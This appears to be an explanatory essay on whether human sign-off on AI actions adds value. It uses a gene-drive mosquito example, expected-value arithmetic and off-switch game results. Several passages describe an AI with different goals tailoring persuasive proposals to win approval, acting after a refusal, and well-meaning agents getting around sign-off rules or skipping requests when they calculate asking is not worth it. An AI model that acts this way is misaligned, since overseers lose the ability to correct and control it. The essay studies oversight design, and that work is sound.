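# Does Human Sign-Off on AI Actions Help Only If the AI Is Aligned?

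## What a sign-off is and why the AI's goals matter to it

Under human sign-off, an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes an action and carries it out only if a designated person, the overseer, approves. The rule is much older than AI. A bank clerk needs a manager's signature for a large transfer, and a surgeon needs the patient's consent. It became a practical question for software once language models, the systems behind chatbots, began to work as agents, meaning that their output triggers real operations. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews agents that query databases, edit code and move laboratory instruments.

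Requiring human sign-off seems obviously worthwhile when an action is dangerous and irreversible, but how much it helps depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. A sceptic would say that sign-off never helps, because an AI that wants what the overseer wants doesn't need permission, and one that doesn't will describe the action in whatever way gets it approved. This argument overlooks AIs that mean well but are mistaken. It also ignores that a sign-off can do more than catch bad proposals.

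### The steps

The AI chooses one action from everything it might do and proposes it to the overseer, so it decides what the overseer is asked to approve, and when. It normally explains what the action will do, why the alternatives are worse, and how confident it is. This explanation matters because an overseer often cannot judge an action just by looking at it. Deleting a folder is routine if a backup exists and a disaster if none does, but the command is the same in both cases. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval prompts for agents, describes this as the difficulty that agents add to an older problem, which is that people have never been good at approving things they cannot fully evaluate.

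Then the AI waits, and in the meantime it must not take any step toward the action or any step that would make the answer irrelevant. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a formal model in which a robot can wait like this, act without asking, or switch itself off.

If the overseer says yes, the approval covers the action as the AI described it, and the AI then has to carry out that action and no other. Software does not guarantee this by itself. Wang (2026), cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed that the action a user approves can differ from the action that runs, and called this "approval laundering".

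When a person rejects an action, it does not happen and things go on as they would have without it. That can still be harmful, as when a patient declines an operation and gets worse. Rejecting one action also doesn't settle what the AI may try next. It may drop the plan or propose a slightly different version an hour later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, therefore recommends that tools let people choose between denying a single action and ruling out an entire approach.

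Few systems ask a person to approve every action. One common design, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls an approval gate, sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules always block the dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, has five permission levels of this kind, from one that asks about everything dangerous to one with no gates. Sign-off falls between a fixed block, where the answer is always no, and delegation, where the AI decides and acts without asking.

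### Instructions, monitoring, off switches and notices

Zhu and Cai point out that the "human in the loop" may set the goal, approve a plan, watch the work, step in halfway or inspect the result, and that each of these people sees something different. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one command, and someone who reviews hundreds of commands may miss the one that matters.

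When a person gives an AI an instruction, the idea is hers and the AI carries it out, so she at least knows what she asked for. In a sign-off, the idea comes from the AI and may be one the overseer would never have thought of. One task often involves both. In an example from Zhu and Cai, an agent told to "handle my travel" can't tell from those words whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable, but it can find out by asking for a sign-off.

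A sign-off differs from monitoring and off switches in what happens when the person does nothing. An AI that needs a sign-off waits for approval, while a monitored AI keeps running unless someone intervenes. Monitoring therefore fails if the overseer is slow or distracted, and an action that takes a second is over before anyone can reach the off switch. The drawback of a sign-off is that a slow or distracted overseer holds up every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, so it reserves approval for points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with monitoring and batch review for the rest.

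If an agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, the overseer has nothing left to decide, and Zhu and Cai call the exchange "notification rather than control". Reviewing finished work is still useful, but according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that a review of their outputs does not pick up.

### A request about mosquitoes

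Suppose an AI asks for permission to release a gene drive that would wipe out a species of mosquito that spreads malaria. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to far more than half of a parent's offspring, whereas an ordinary gene passes to about half. A change carried by a few released insects can therefore become the most common version in the local population. If the change also damages the mosquitoes' ability to reproduce, the population shrinks. Abram, Bouyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Considerations for Postrelease Environmental Safety Monitoring of Gene Drive-Modified Mosquitoes* that such drives have worked in cages, that scientists are planning field tests, and that every test will need a regulator's approval first.

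Gene-drive mosquitoes could do a great deal of good against malaria, which killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to Fredros Okumu's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* in Think Global Health. Of those deaths, 95% were in the World Health Organization's African region, where children under five made up roughly three quarters of the dead. But there is no obvious way to reverse a release, because the most advanced drives travel with the insects and are designed to persist indefinitely.

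The overseer in the story is a health minister with good advisers. The AI tells her clearly and confidently that the mosquito will disappear, deaths will fall steeply, no other carrier will take its place, and the animals and plants around it will cope. She can understand all of these claims but can check almost none of them.

Her advisers cannot help here, because the science has not got that far. When one mosquito species declines, another may replace it. Abram and colleagues mention reports that a shortage of *Anopheles gambiae* favours its relative *Anopheles arabiensis*, and places where other species replaced *Anopheles funestus* after conventional control eliminated it. The species that replaced *funestus* were poorer carriers of malaria, but the worry is that a newcomer could be a better one. Some effects of this sort are difficult or impossible to study before a release, since no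 cage reproduces the scale of an ecosystem. Gene-drive models have mostly covered a single mosquito species, and according to *A model-informed target product profile for population modification gene drives*, reliable models of several species together do not exist yet. Predicting the effects on flowers would take far more knowledge of how mosquitoes pollinate plants than anyone has, according to *Mosquito pollination of plants*. Even after a release, the European Food Safety Authority concluded, by Abram and colleagues' account, it would be extremely difficult to detect ecological change and tie it to the drive.

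The AI in the story has better forecasts than all of these people. At any rate, it tells the minister that it has.

### Three AIs that could have sent the same message

Whether an AI is "aligned" depends on the definition. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several, including one on which an AI is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Under that definition, an AI that makes a bad mistake is misaligned, so the word doesn't help distinguish an honest mistake from a hostile plan. A narrower definition, intent alignment, suits sign-off better. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned in this sense if it is trying to do what you want it to do. This definition concerns motive, not knowledge or skill. An assistant who is trying to do what you want is still aligned if they misunderstand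 a request or fail to foresee a side effect.

On this definition, three quite different AIs could have sent the minister exactly the same message. One shares her goals and makes correct forecasts, so her refusal would prevent a good outcome.

Another AI is well-meaning but mistaken. It may be wrong about the facts and, for example, fail to foresee that a worse mosquito will move into the empty niche. Or it may be wrong about the minister, perhaps by mistakenly assuming that she would accept the loss of some wetland species to end malaria sooner.

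The remaining possibility is an AI with different goals. Christiano's stock example is an AI that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish. In the mosquito story, the AI might want the release because it brings money, laboratories or influence under its control, and mention malaria because that will persuade the minister. If such an AI wants her trust for some later purpose, it has good reason to send her excellent proposals now. Well-meaning AIs also make mistakes, so the quality of a proposal is only weak evidence about an AI's goals.

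Developers take both bad cases seriously. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says people must be able to find and correct problems in a model because it could have "harmful values or mistaken views".

### Sharing goals, being honest, obeying

Wanting the right things, telling the truth and accepting a refusal are separate qualities, though people tend to treat them as one when they imagine a good AI. An AI that shares the minister's goals might still deceive her by leaving out a forecast that would frighten her, because it is sure the drive will save lives and thinks she is timid. It might also release the mosquitoes after she refuses. An AI can also be honest without sharing her goals, just as a seller who is after a customer's money can quote the true price.

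Some researchers propose designing an AI to obey people without sharing their goals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an AI whose only goal is that its principal (the person it works for) keeps the power to correct it. If the principal tells it to draw cats, it does so even though it doesn't care about cat pictures, because ignoring even one command would weaken that power. Compliance here means that the AI waits for the answer and abides by it, whatever its goals are. A compliant AI can still object openly. Askell and colleagues list support for human oversight separately from honesty and good values, and say it doesn't require blind obedience, only that the model not undermine the people who act as a check on it.

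*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI separate scores for deference, truthfulness and usefulness at the task. The AI maximises a weighted sum of these and two other scores, which protect the off switch and penalise drastic side effects. The deference score is +1 if the AI waits for the human and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off. The truthfulness score is +1 if every sentence the AI utters is true and −1 otherwise. Usefulness has the smallest weight, small enough that no gain in it can outweigh a lie or a failure to wait. Nayebi also proves that being open to correction and benefiting the human are logically independent, since a policy can meet the conditions for correctability and leave the human worse off on average, or benefit the human and violate those conditions.

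In Nayebi's setting, the guarantee that the human does not lose on average depends partly on the human. It requires her to refuse whenever the action looks worse than stopping, given what she knows. It also requires stopping to be no worse than neutral on average. The guarantee does not hold if the overseer is inattentive, even if the AI is obedient.

### What the overseer may lack

This kind of vigilance is only as good as the overseer's information, which could come from two sources, and having one does not give her the other. She may be able to assess the action, which means telling a good proposal from a bad one by what she can inspect herself. Or she may have grounds to presume good faith, which means reason to believe that the proposal and the AI's account of it are honest attempts to serve her.

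When calendar software prompts someone to approve moving a lunch, she can see the calendar, and the software has no goal of its own that the move would serve.

A programmer who reviews a code change from an AI she does not trust can assess it without assuming anything about the AI's motives. As Zhu and Cai describe it, version control shows what changed, the tests run regardless of those motives, and she can often revert a change that fails. This protection is partial because a harmful change can be in code that the tests don't cover.

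An AI can act in good faith even when the person overseeing it cannot assess its actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler alone in a self-driving car whose purpose is to get the child to preschool safely. They conclude that a responsible car would not offer a toddler the off switch at all, because the child could hardly understand a problem with the driving, let alone respond to it. If the car asked for approval before each lane change, the toddler would be just as likely to say yes to a bad manoeuvre as to a good one. The car's good faith removes the worry that it has different goals, but it could still be mistaken or have bad brakes.

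The health minister cannot check the forecasts, and all she knows about the AI's motives is what it has written to her. That message would read the same whether the AI was well-meaning but mistaken, had different goals, or neither. Her sign-off might still have some effect. It could catch an error or stop a hostile plan, and it delays the release, leaves a record of who approved it, and makes it a human decision. Some of these effects may depend on the AI's goals and others may not. Which benefits of the sign-off remain in each of these three cases?

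## When a yes or no changes the outcome

The minister's answer affects the mosquitoes only if she says no. When she says yes, the AI does what it would have done without asking, just later. So the value of asking her is the harm she avoids by refusing bad proposals, minus the good she gives up by refusing good ones and any losses from asking, such as delay.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to software agents that rely on stored facts, such as a customer's address, and must decide whether to check them again before acting. If the agent will ship the parcel whatever the check finds, the check adds its own cost without lowering the average loss. Wang and colleagues credit the principle to a 1966 paper by Howard.

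### What asking is worth

With probability w, the action proposed to the minister is good. With probability m, it is harmful because a well-meaning AI has made a mistake. With probability d, it is harmful because the AI has different goals. The three probabilities add up to 1. A good proposal from an AI with different goals counts as good for this one decision.

A good action brings a gain G and a bad one a loss L. Refusal counts as zero, so G and L both compare the action with what would have happened if she had refused. Asking costs c, which includes her time and any harm from waiting. Finally, a_W is the chance that she approves when the action is good, a_M the chance that she approves an honest mistake, and a_D the chance that she approves a harmful proposal from an AI with different goals. The value of sign-off, compared with letting the AI act, is then

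m(1 − a_M)L + d(1 − a_D)L − w(1 − a_W)G − c

In the first term, m is the probability that the proposal is an honest mistake, 1 − a_M is the chance that she refuses it, and L is the loss that her refusal avoids. The next term is the same calculation for an AI with different goals. The term with the minus sign is the expected loss from refusing good actions, which is the probability that the action is good, times the chance that she refuses it, times the gain she gives up.

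If the total is positive, asking beats delegation. But the minister could also issue a standing refusal, a fixed rule that nobody ever releases a gene drive, which gives exactly zero. A sign-off is worth having only if it beats both delegation and a standing refusal.

Economists have used nearly the same arithmetic for decades. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, model an organisation that accepts or rejects projects. Some are good and some are bad, reviewers approve the good ones more often than the bad ones, and each review costs something. Their model has only one kind of bad project. Here it matters why a proposal is bad, because an AI with different goals can choose its arguments to get a yes, and so a_D may be much higher than a_M. (Economic models of accepting advice go further and work out the chance of a yes from what the adviser and the listener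 each want.)

### The mosquito release in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a good release brings a gain of 10 and a bad one a loss of 1,000. The loss is so large because a release may be impossible to undo.

Suppose also that the AI is very good. Its proposal is right with probability 0.98, an honest mistake with probability 0.015, and harmful because of different goals with probability 0.005. The minister approves 95% of good proposals, 30% of honest mistakes and 90% of harmful proposals from an AI with different goals. The 90% reflects the effort such an AI puts into persuading her, whereas an AI that is honestly mistaken may mention the very doubt that leads her to refuse. Leaving out the cost of asking, the averages come out like this:

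| Case | Probability | Chance of approval | Acting freely | With sign-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.98 | 0.95 | +9.8 | +9.31 | −0.49 |
| Mistaken | 0.015 | 0.3 | −15 | −4.5 | +10.5 |
| Different goals | 0.005 | 0.9 | −5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 1 | | −10.2 | +0.31 | +10.51 |

Letting the AI act gives −10.2, even though it is right 98 times out of 100. A bad action loses a hundred times what a good one gains, so letting the AI act is better than refusing everything only if the chance of a bad action is below about 1%, and here it is 2%. Refusing everything gives 0. The sign-off gives +0.31, so it is the best of the three by a small margin.

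Of the 11 units of loss that the sign-off avoids, 10.5 come from honest mistakes and 0.5 from the AI with different goals. Honest mistakes are three times as likely in this example, but most of the gap arises because the minister refuses 70% of them and only 10% of the hostile proposals.

The hostile case has a large effect on the result. If the minister always approved the hostile proposals, the 0.5 would disappear and the total would drop from +0.31 to −0.19, so always refusing would be better. If she were certain that the AI meant well, and that half a percent moved to the good proposals, the sign-off would be worth +4.86. A one-in-two-hundred doubt about the AI's goals therefore removes most of the sign-off's value. Without that doubt, she could be wrong about the facts much more often and still do better than by always refusing.

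### Why uninformed approval never helps

Now suppose that the minister cannot tell the cases apart at all. She approves with the same chance, a, whether the proposal is good, mistaken or hostile. This is uninformed approval. Write V for the value of letting the AI act freely, so that V = wG − mL − dL. Putting a in place of all three approval chances, the sign-off gives

waG − maL − daL − c = a(wG − mL − dL) − c = aV − c

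Before subtracting any loss from asking, uninformed approval yields aV, where V is the value of letting the AI act freely and a is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. If V is negative, aV is at most zero, so a standing refusal does at least as well. If V is positive, aV is at most V, so delegation does at least as well. Any loss from asking only lowers the result, so uninformed approval never beats the better of delegation and standing refusal.

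In the mosquito example V is −10.2, so a minister who indiscriminately signs 90% of proposals gets −9.18 and one who signs 10% gets −1.02. Both would do better to refuse every time. If the loss from a bad release were only 100, V would be +7.8, and signing 90% would give 7.02, a tenth less than signing every proposal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this argument from the robot's side. If a person presses the off switch at random, regardless of whether the action is good for her, a robot that serves her never gains by waiting for her answer. It does at least as well by acting if it expects the action to help her, or by switching itself off if it expects harm.

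The proof holds even if the minister is diligent. She might read every page the AI sends, question it for a week and refuse half of what it proposes, but the result would still be aV − c if she were equally likely to refuse good and bad proposals. If she approves bad proposals more often than good ones, which could happen if hostile AIs are more persuasive than honest ones, the sign-off does even worse.

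This makes it hard to judge a sign-off from its refusal rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a more informative test, in which reviewers unknowingly receive proposals with serious errors and the system blocks those actions before they take effect. It also notes that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the official policy states. This is the case where a equals 1 in the formula, and the sign-off is then delegation with the added burden of asking.

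Adding more people does not solve the problem either. If two uninformed overseers must both agree, the chance of approval becomes a² and the result is a²V, again a fraction of V. Two somewhat informed overseers can do better. If two ministers judge independently, each with the approval chances in the table, and a release needs both signatures, the value rises from +0.31 to about +3.44. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), enough reviewers in the right arrangement can reach perfect decisions as long as their judgements are "not purely random", and the only obstacle is the cost of reviewing. However, this requires their errors to be independent, and two ministers who read the same message from the same AI are likely to be fooled together. Even with full independence, nearly all the improvement comes from catching honest mistakes, while the expected loss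 from hostile proposals falls only from 4.5 to 4.05.

### How much better than chance she must be

Some ability to tell good from bad is necessary, but it may not be enough. In the mosquito example, the expected loss from bad actions is 20 and the expected gain from good ones is 9.8, a ratio of 2.04. To do better than refusing everything, the minister must therefore approve good proposals more than 2.04 times as often as bad ones, even if asking her has no drawbacks. She approves 95% of the good ones and, averaging over honest mistakes and hostile proposals, 45% of the bad ones. That ratio is 2.11, so she comes out only slightly ahead. In the user study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 91.7% of benign requests and 55.0% of unsafe ones, a ratio of about 1.7, which would not have been enough in the mosquito example.

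The rate of unsafe approvals has to be judged together with the rate at which people refuse safe actions. A prompt can bring unsafe approvals down to zero by frightening people into refusing everything, but then it has the same effect as a blanket ban and is slower and more expensive.

Some accounts of human review leave this problem out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the harm from an unreviewed one. The formula omits harm from actions that a reviewer approved by mistake, so it leads to the advice that people should review everything a high-stakes agent does. In the mosquito example, the sign-off would be worth +9.8 with a reviewer who never errs, but it is worth only +0.31 with the minister, who does err.

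The best choice also depends on L, the loss from a bad release. If the minister's approval chances stay the same and L is below about 45, the AI should act without asking, because her wrong refusals would do more harm than her right ones would prevent. Between about 45 and 1,034, the AI should ask. Above 1,034, she should refuse without looking at the proposal, because the occasional good proposal she approves would not make up for the bad ones.

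Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a single check that is right equally often whether the stored fact is true or false. As the harm from a wrong action rises, the best choice can change from acting without a check to checking first, and then to declining without a check. If the check is imperfect, then beyond some level of harm even a favourable result cannot justify acting. A check remains worthwhile at any level of harm only if it is perfect and takes little enough effort.

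A fallible overseer does the most good when the stakes are moderate, although people usually argue for human sign-off by pointing to the most dangerous actions. One fair objection is that overseers adjust to the stakes. A minister who knew that a mistake would mean a loss of 10,000 would presumably look harder and approve less. That helps if she becomes more selective, so that the ratio of good to bad approvals goes up. If she only becomes more reluctant about everything, the ratio stays the same and refusing every such action is still better.

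Sign-off can also lose its value because the AI improves. Sah and Stiglitz found that if nearly all the projects are good, any scrutiny is undesirable. With the minister's approval chances and three honest mistakes for every hostile proposal, she blocks more good than harm once fewer than about one proposal in 1,100 is bad. But she would need some way to know that the AI was that reliable.

### The assumptions

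The calculation so far assumes that the AI complies, that refusal is harmless, and that the AI does not adapt its proposals to the sign-off.

If an AI with different goals releases the mosquitoes after the minister refuses, the result is the same as if she had said yes, and a_D is effectively 1. She loses the 0.5 she gained from refusing such an AI. A well-meaning AI may also fail to comply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is certain what its human wants has a reason to wait for the human's decision only if the human never decides wrongly.

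Harmless refusal is more complicated, because zero doesn't mean that nobody gets hurt. If the minister refuses a good release, people continue to die of malaria, at a rate of nearly 1,700 a day on the 2024 figures that Abram and colleagues cite. The formula counts those deaths as the benefit G that she forgoes. People also die while she decides, and those deaths belong in c, the cost of asking. Esvelt (2025), in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, writes that "a single day of unnecessary delay is a moral catastrophe". On the numbers above, a cost of asking of 0.31, about 3% of what a good release is worth, would cancel the sign-off's whole advantage over a standing refusal.

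The assumption fails when refusal leaves the minister worse off than if the AI had never asked, or when the harm from refusing differs between the three cases. A hostile AI could choose to ask at a moment when saying no is dangerous, and sometimes she has no time to answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it, and concludes that approval of each action is not an option if the available time is shorter. The result about uninformed approval still holds in all these cases. Whatever refusal is worth, an uninformed overseer gets a mixture of its average value and the value of acting, which cannot be higher than the better of the two.

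A sign-off also lets the minister only approve or reject the proposal, when changing it may be better than either. Esvelt distinguishes between a drive that could spread from one insect to a whole species and a localised drive, which becomes much more common near the release site and then dwindles. The localised version would make L far smaller, but the minister might never see that option if the AI did not offer it.

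The assumption that proposals do not adapt is the weakest of the three, at least for an AI with different goals. Such an AI chooses what to propose and how to argue for it, so it can learn what the minister approves and send her more of that. Sah and Stiglitz point out a similar effect in companies in their 1985 paper: the people who develop projects respond to what gets accepted, so the mix of projects depends on how the organisation decides. In the formula, adaptation raises a_D. Adaptation could also help the minister, if a hostile AI expects a refusal and never makes the proposal. In that case d falls, and her sign-off has prevented harm without her refusing anything. The formula does not count this effect.

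The minister's own behaviour also changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. The minister's chance of approving the thousandth request may therefore be very different from the chance of approving the first.

### What else a sign-off can do

The formula covers only what the minister's yes or no does to the outcome. People ask for sign-offs for other reasons too, and the reasons worth separating are these:

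- **Catching errors:** the overseer notices that the action would not do what the AI expects.
- **Supplying preferences:** she knows what she wants, or what the people she represents want, and the AI does not.
- **Supplying facts:** she knows something about the situation that the AI lacks, such as plans to drain a marsh near the release site.
- **Delay:** the wait gives people time to learn more, object or change their minds.
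- **Proof of authorisation:** a laboratory or a border official can confirm that someone with the power to permit the action did so.
- **A record:** investigators can later see what the AI proposed, what it claimed and who agreed.
- **Responsibility:** a particular person answers for the decision.
- **Consent:** someone entitled to agree to the action has agreed to it.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe nine reasons why lawmakers might require a person to take part in an algorithm's decision. The person may correct the system, act as a backstop when it breaks down, justify its decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, be accountable, show that someone has done something about the risks (a "stand-in" role), slow things down, keep a job (a "warm body" role), or help users deal with the system.

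Some items on the two lists match directly. Delay is their "friction", and responsibility is their accountability role. They add an unflattering version of that role, the "liability sponge", who takes the blame without having had any real power over the result.

Their corrective role includes the first three functions above. For error correction, they cite a Michigan computer system that accused people of unemployment fraud. When the system worked alone, 93% of its accusations were wrong, and even when a human reviewed them, 44% were wrong. Human review may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others in ways that affected the error rate.

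Crootof and colleagues also describe "situational correction", in which a person adapts the algorithm's answer to a particular case. Suppose software estimates the risk of a treatment assuming that the patient could have a blood transfusion. The estimate is wrong if the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or if the hospital has no blood. The doctor supplies the patient's preference in the first case and a fact about the hospital in the second. The list above separates preferences from facts because an AI that can forecast almost anything about hospitals may still not know what a patient wants.

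Consent is close to their dignitary role but not the same. In their account, dignity concerns respect for the person the algorithm decides about, who may not be the person who signs. A health minister can authorise a release without any villager's agreement. *Reinventing malaria control*, a review of malaria interventions, calls it effectively impossible to get informed consent from everyone in a trial region.

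None of the nine roles clearly covers proof of authorisation or keeping a record. The stand-in role comes closest, since a signature shows that somebody did something, but a laboratory that receives an order needs to know who approved exactly what. These functions are more prominent in the design of software agents. In *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, approval requests interrupt risky actions so that a user can confirm that an operation matches her real intention. The system then stores the answer, who gave it, what it covered and which version of the policy applied.

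The roles that the shorter list omits have little to do with approving a proposal. A pilot who takes over when the autopilot fails is a backstop, and a tax adviser who enters a client's figures into a program is an interface, but neither decides whether the machine may act. Justification is harder to classify, because an overseer who understands her decision can explain it, but a signature alone doesn't provide a reason. None of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list concerns a machine that works against its users, so the list cannot settle which functions would still work in that case.

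Crootof and colleagues insist that lawmakers state which role the human is meant to play, because different roles have different requirements. Someone who is there to correct errors needs the power to change the result. Someone who is there to explain a decision needs to understand it but doesn't need the power to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there to take the blame, may only need to be present. In their example, an automated truck must have an alert human at the wheel. The human may be there to correct the software, to preserve a driving job or to take the blame after a crash, and unless lawmakers say which, nobody can judge whether the requirement has worked.

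## Correcting a well-meaning AI that is mistaken

If the minister could be certain that the AI meant well, she could treat every bad proposal as an honest mistake. She could help by noticing an error, telling the AI what she wants, or telling it a fact it lacks. An AI that shares her goals would welcome this help, so it might ask for her approval even if no rule forced it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their off-switch game to find out when an AI would do so.

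### The off-switch game

The players are a human and a robot, here the minister and her AI. The AI has one action in mind and moves first. It can act immediately, which includes disabling the off switch or otherwise getting around her. It can propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the AI off. Or it can switch itself off.

If the action happens, both players receive U, its value to the human. Otherwise, both receive zero. The human knows U, but she cannot write down everything she wants and hand it to the AI, so the AI has only beliefs about how large U might be. Its only aim is to make her payoff as high as possible.

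Let π(U) be the chance that she approves an action that is worth U to her. The AI's incentive to ask, Δ, is then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average according to the AI's beliefs. The first term is what the AI expects from asking. The AI subtracts what it expects from the better of its other options, which are acting (worth E[U] on average) and switching itself off (worth zero). If Δ is positive, the AI does better by asking.

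Suppose the AI thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking is then worth 9 − 5 = 4. The value of asking depends on who answers:

| Overseer | Approves good actions | Approves bad actions | Value of asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 9 | +5 |
| Fallible | 80% | 30% | 5.7 | +1.7 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 2 | −2 |

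The AI gains by asking the fallible overseer, even though she blocks a fifth of the good actions and lets through nearly a third of the bad ones. With an overseer who decided by coin flip, it would do better to act without asking.

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the perfect overseer, who approves an action exactly when it does her no harm. With her, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either way, because she lets the AI act when the action is good and stops it when acting would leave it worse off. This holds even if the AI is very confident, although the gain shrinks. If the AI were 99% sure of the +10, acting would be worth 9.4 and asking a perfect overseer 9.9, so asking would add only 0.5.

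Corollary 1 gives the matching result for an AI that is certain what the action is worth. Asking lowers the expected value unless the overseer never decides wrongly. If the AI is sure the action is worth 10 and the overseer refuses one good action in a hundred, asking is worth 9.9 on average and acting is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a cooperative AI defers because it is uncertain about a person's preferences and assumes she is good at choosing what she prefers.

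Both players receive the same payoff, so if the AI's beliefs are accurate, Δ also measures what the sign-off is worth to the minister. Δ is the earlier value formula without the hostile case or the burden of asking. It compares asking with the better of acting without asking and doing nothing. A sign-off rule requires the AI to ask regardless of Δ, but if the AI calculates that Δ is negative, it has a well-meant reason to get around the rule.

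### Overseers who make mistakes

To model a fallible human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. Her chance of approving an action is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and β measures how unreliable she is. If β is close to zero, she is nearly perfect, and if it is very large, her choice is close to random. With β equal to 10, she would approve 73% of the +10 actions and fewer than 1% of the −50 ones, and asking her would be worth about 6.5.

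For the mosquito release, it is generous to assume that the minister is best at spotting the worst disasters. That would be reasonable if a disaster looked like one beforehand, but she sees the same forecasts whether or not the release will let in a deadlier mosquito.

With this kind of human, and with beliefs about U that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

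Here π′(U) is how steeply her chance of approval rises as the action gets better, so it measures how well she tells good actions from bad ones. P(C) is the probability that her decision overrides the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if something random, such as lightning, triggered the off switch. The AI therefore has more reason to ask when it is unsure and she judges well, and less when it expects the action to be very good or very bad.

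The toddler in the self-driving car is the extreme case, because the car has almost no doubt about its purpose and the toddler has almost no ability to judge its decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the argument would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the overseer's ability to reason about the decision.

In the paper's simulations, the human gets the most value if the AI's uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. An overconfident AI is hard to correct, while one that is too unsure is not much use because it cannot identify which proposals are worth making.

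Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about bell curves and about which mistakes people make. They show that the AI's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. In the example, the fallible overseer prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.7 × 50 = 3.5 and blocks an average gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, which leaves the 1.7 in the table. Five numbers are enough only if her accuracy doesn't vary with the size of the gain or loss. Otherwise the formula can overstate her value, if she stops only small harms, or understate it, if she misses those but stops catastrophes.

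A confident AI expects to gain from asking a human only if the human rarely errs. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob expects to do better by booking without asking.

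Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning her answer. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose freely, hearing it would never make the expected result worse. But if her error rate is 2%, Rob would book the hotel even after hearing her say no, because it would consider a mistake more likely than a real objection. A sign-off requires Rob to give up the freedom to ignore her, and an AI that seeks only information has no reason to do that.

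The off-switch game also assumes that the AI incurs no penalty for asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that deference can break down if there is such a penalty, if the human is not rational, or if the game is repeated. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) In the example above, the AI that is 99% sure gains only 0.5 by asking a perfect overseer, so it has no reason to ask if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.5.

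Competition can give an AI more reason to act without human approval. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond examine in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether AIs still defer to humans when several AIs interact. If two rival countries each have an AI that expects the other AI to act without approval, waiting could give the rival an advantage. Both AIs may then act, although each would have waited if it had been alone.

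### Facts that only the human has

In the basic game, the human's advantage is that she knows what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that an AI could know her preferences exactly and still need an off switch, because the two may know different things about the world. If the AI lacks a crucial fact, it may choose an action that she knows would be disastrous. In the mosquito story, an AI that understands the minister's values perfectly might not know that engineers will drain the marsh next month.

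Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when neither side has all the facts. In one of their examples, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Their payoffs are:

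| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks and can say nothing about the code, the overseer's best policy is to approve if she has the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code does little damage on the wrong system, and she can now infer from the AI's question that the code is new. So even a well-meaning AI with a perfectly rational overseer can have good reason not to ask every time.

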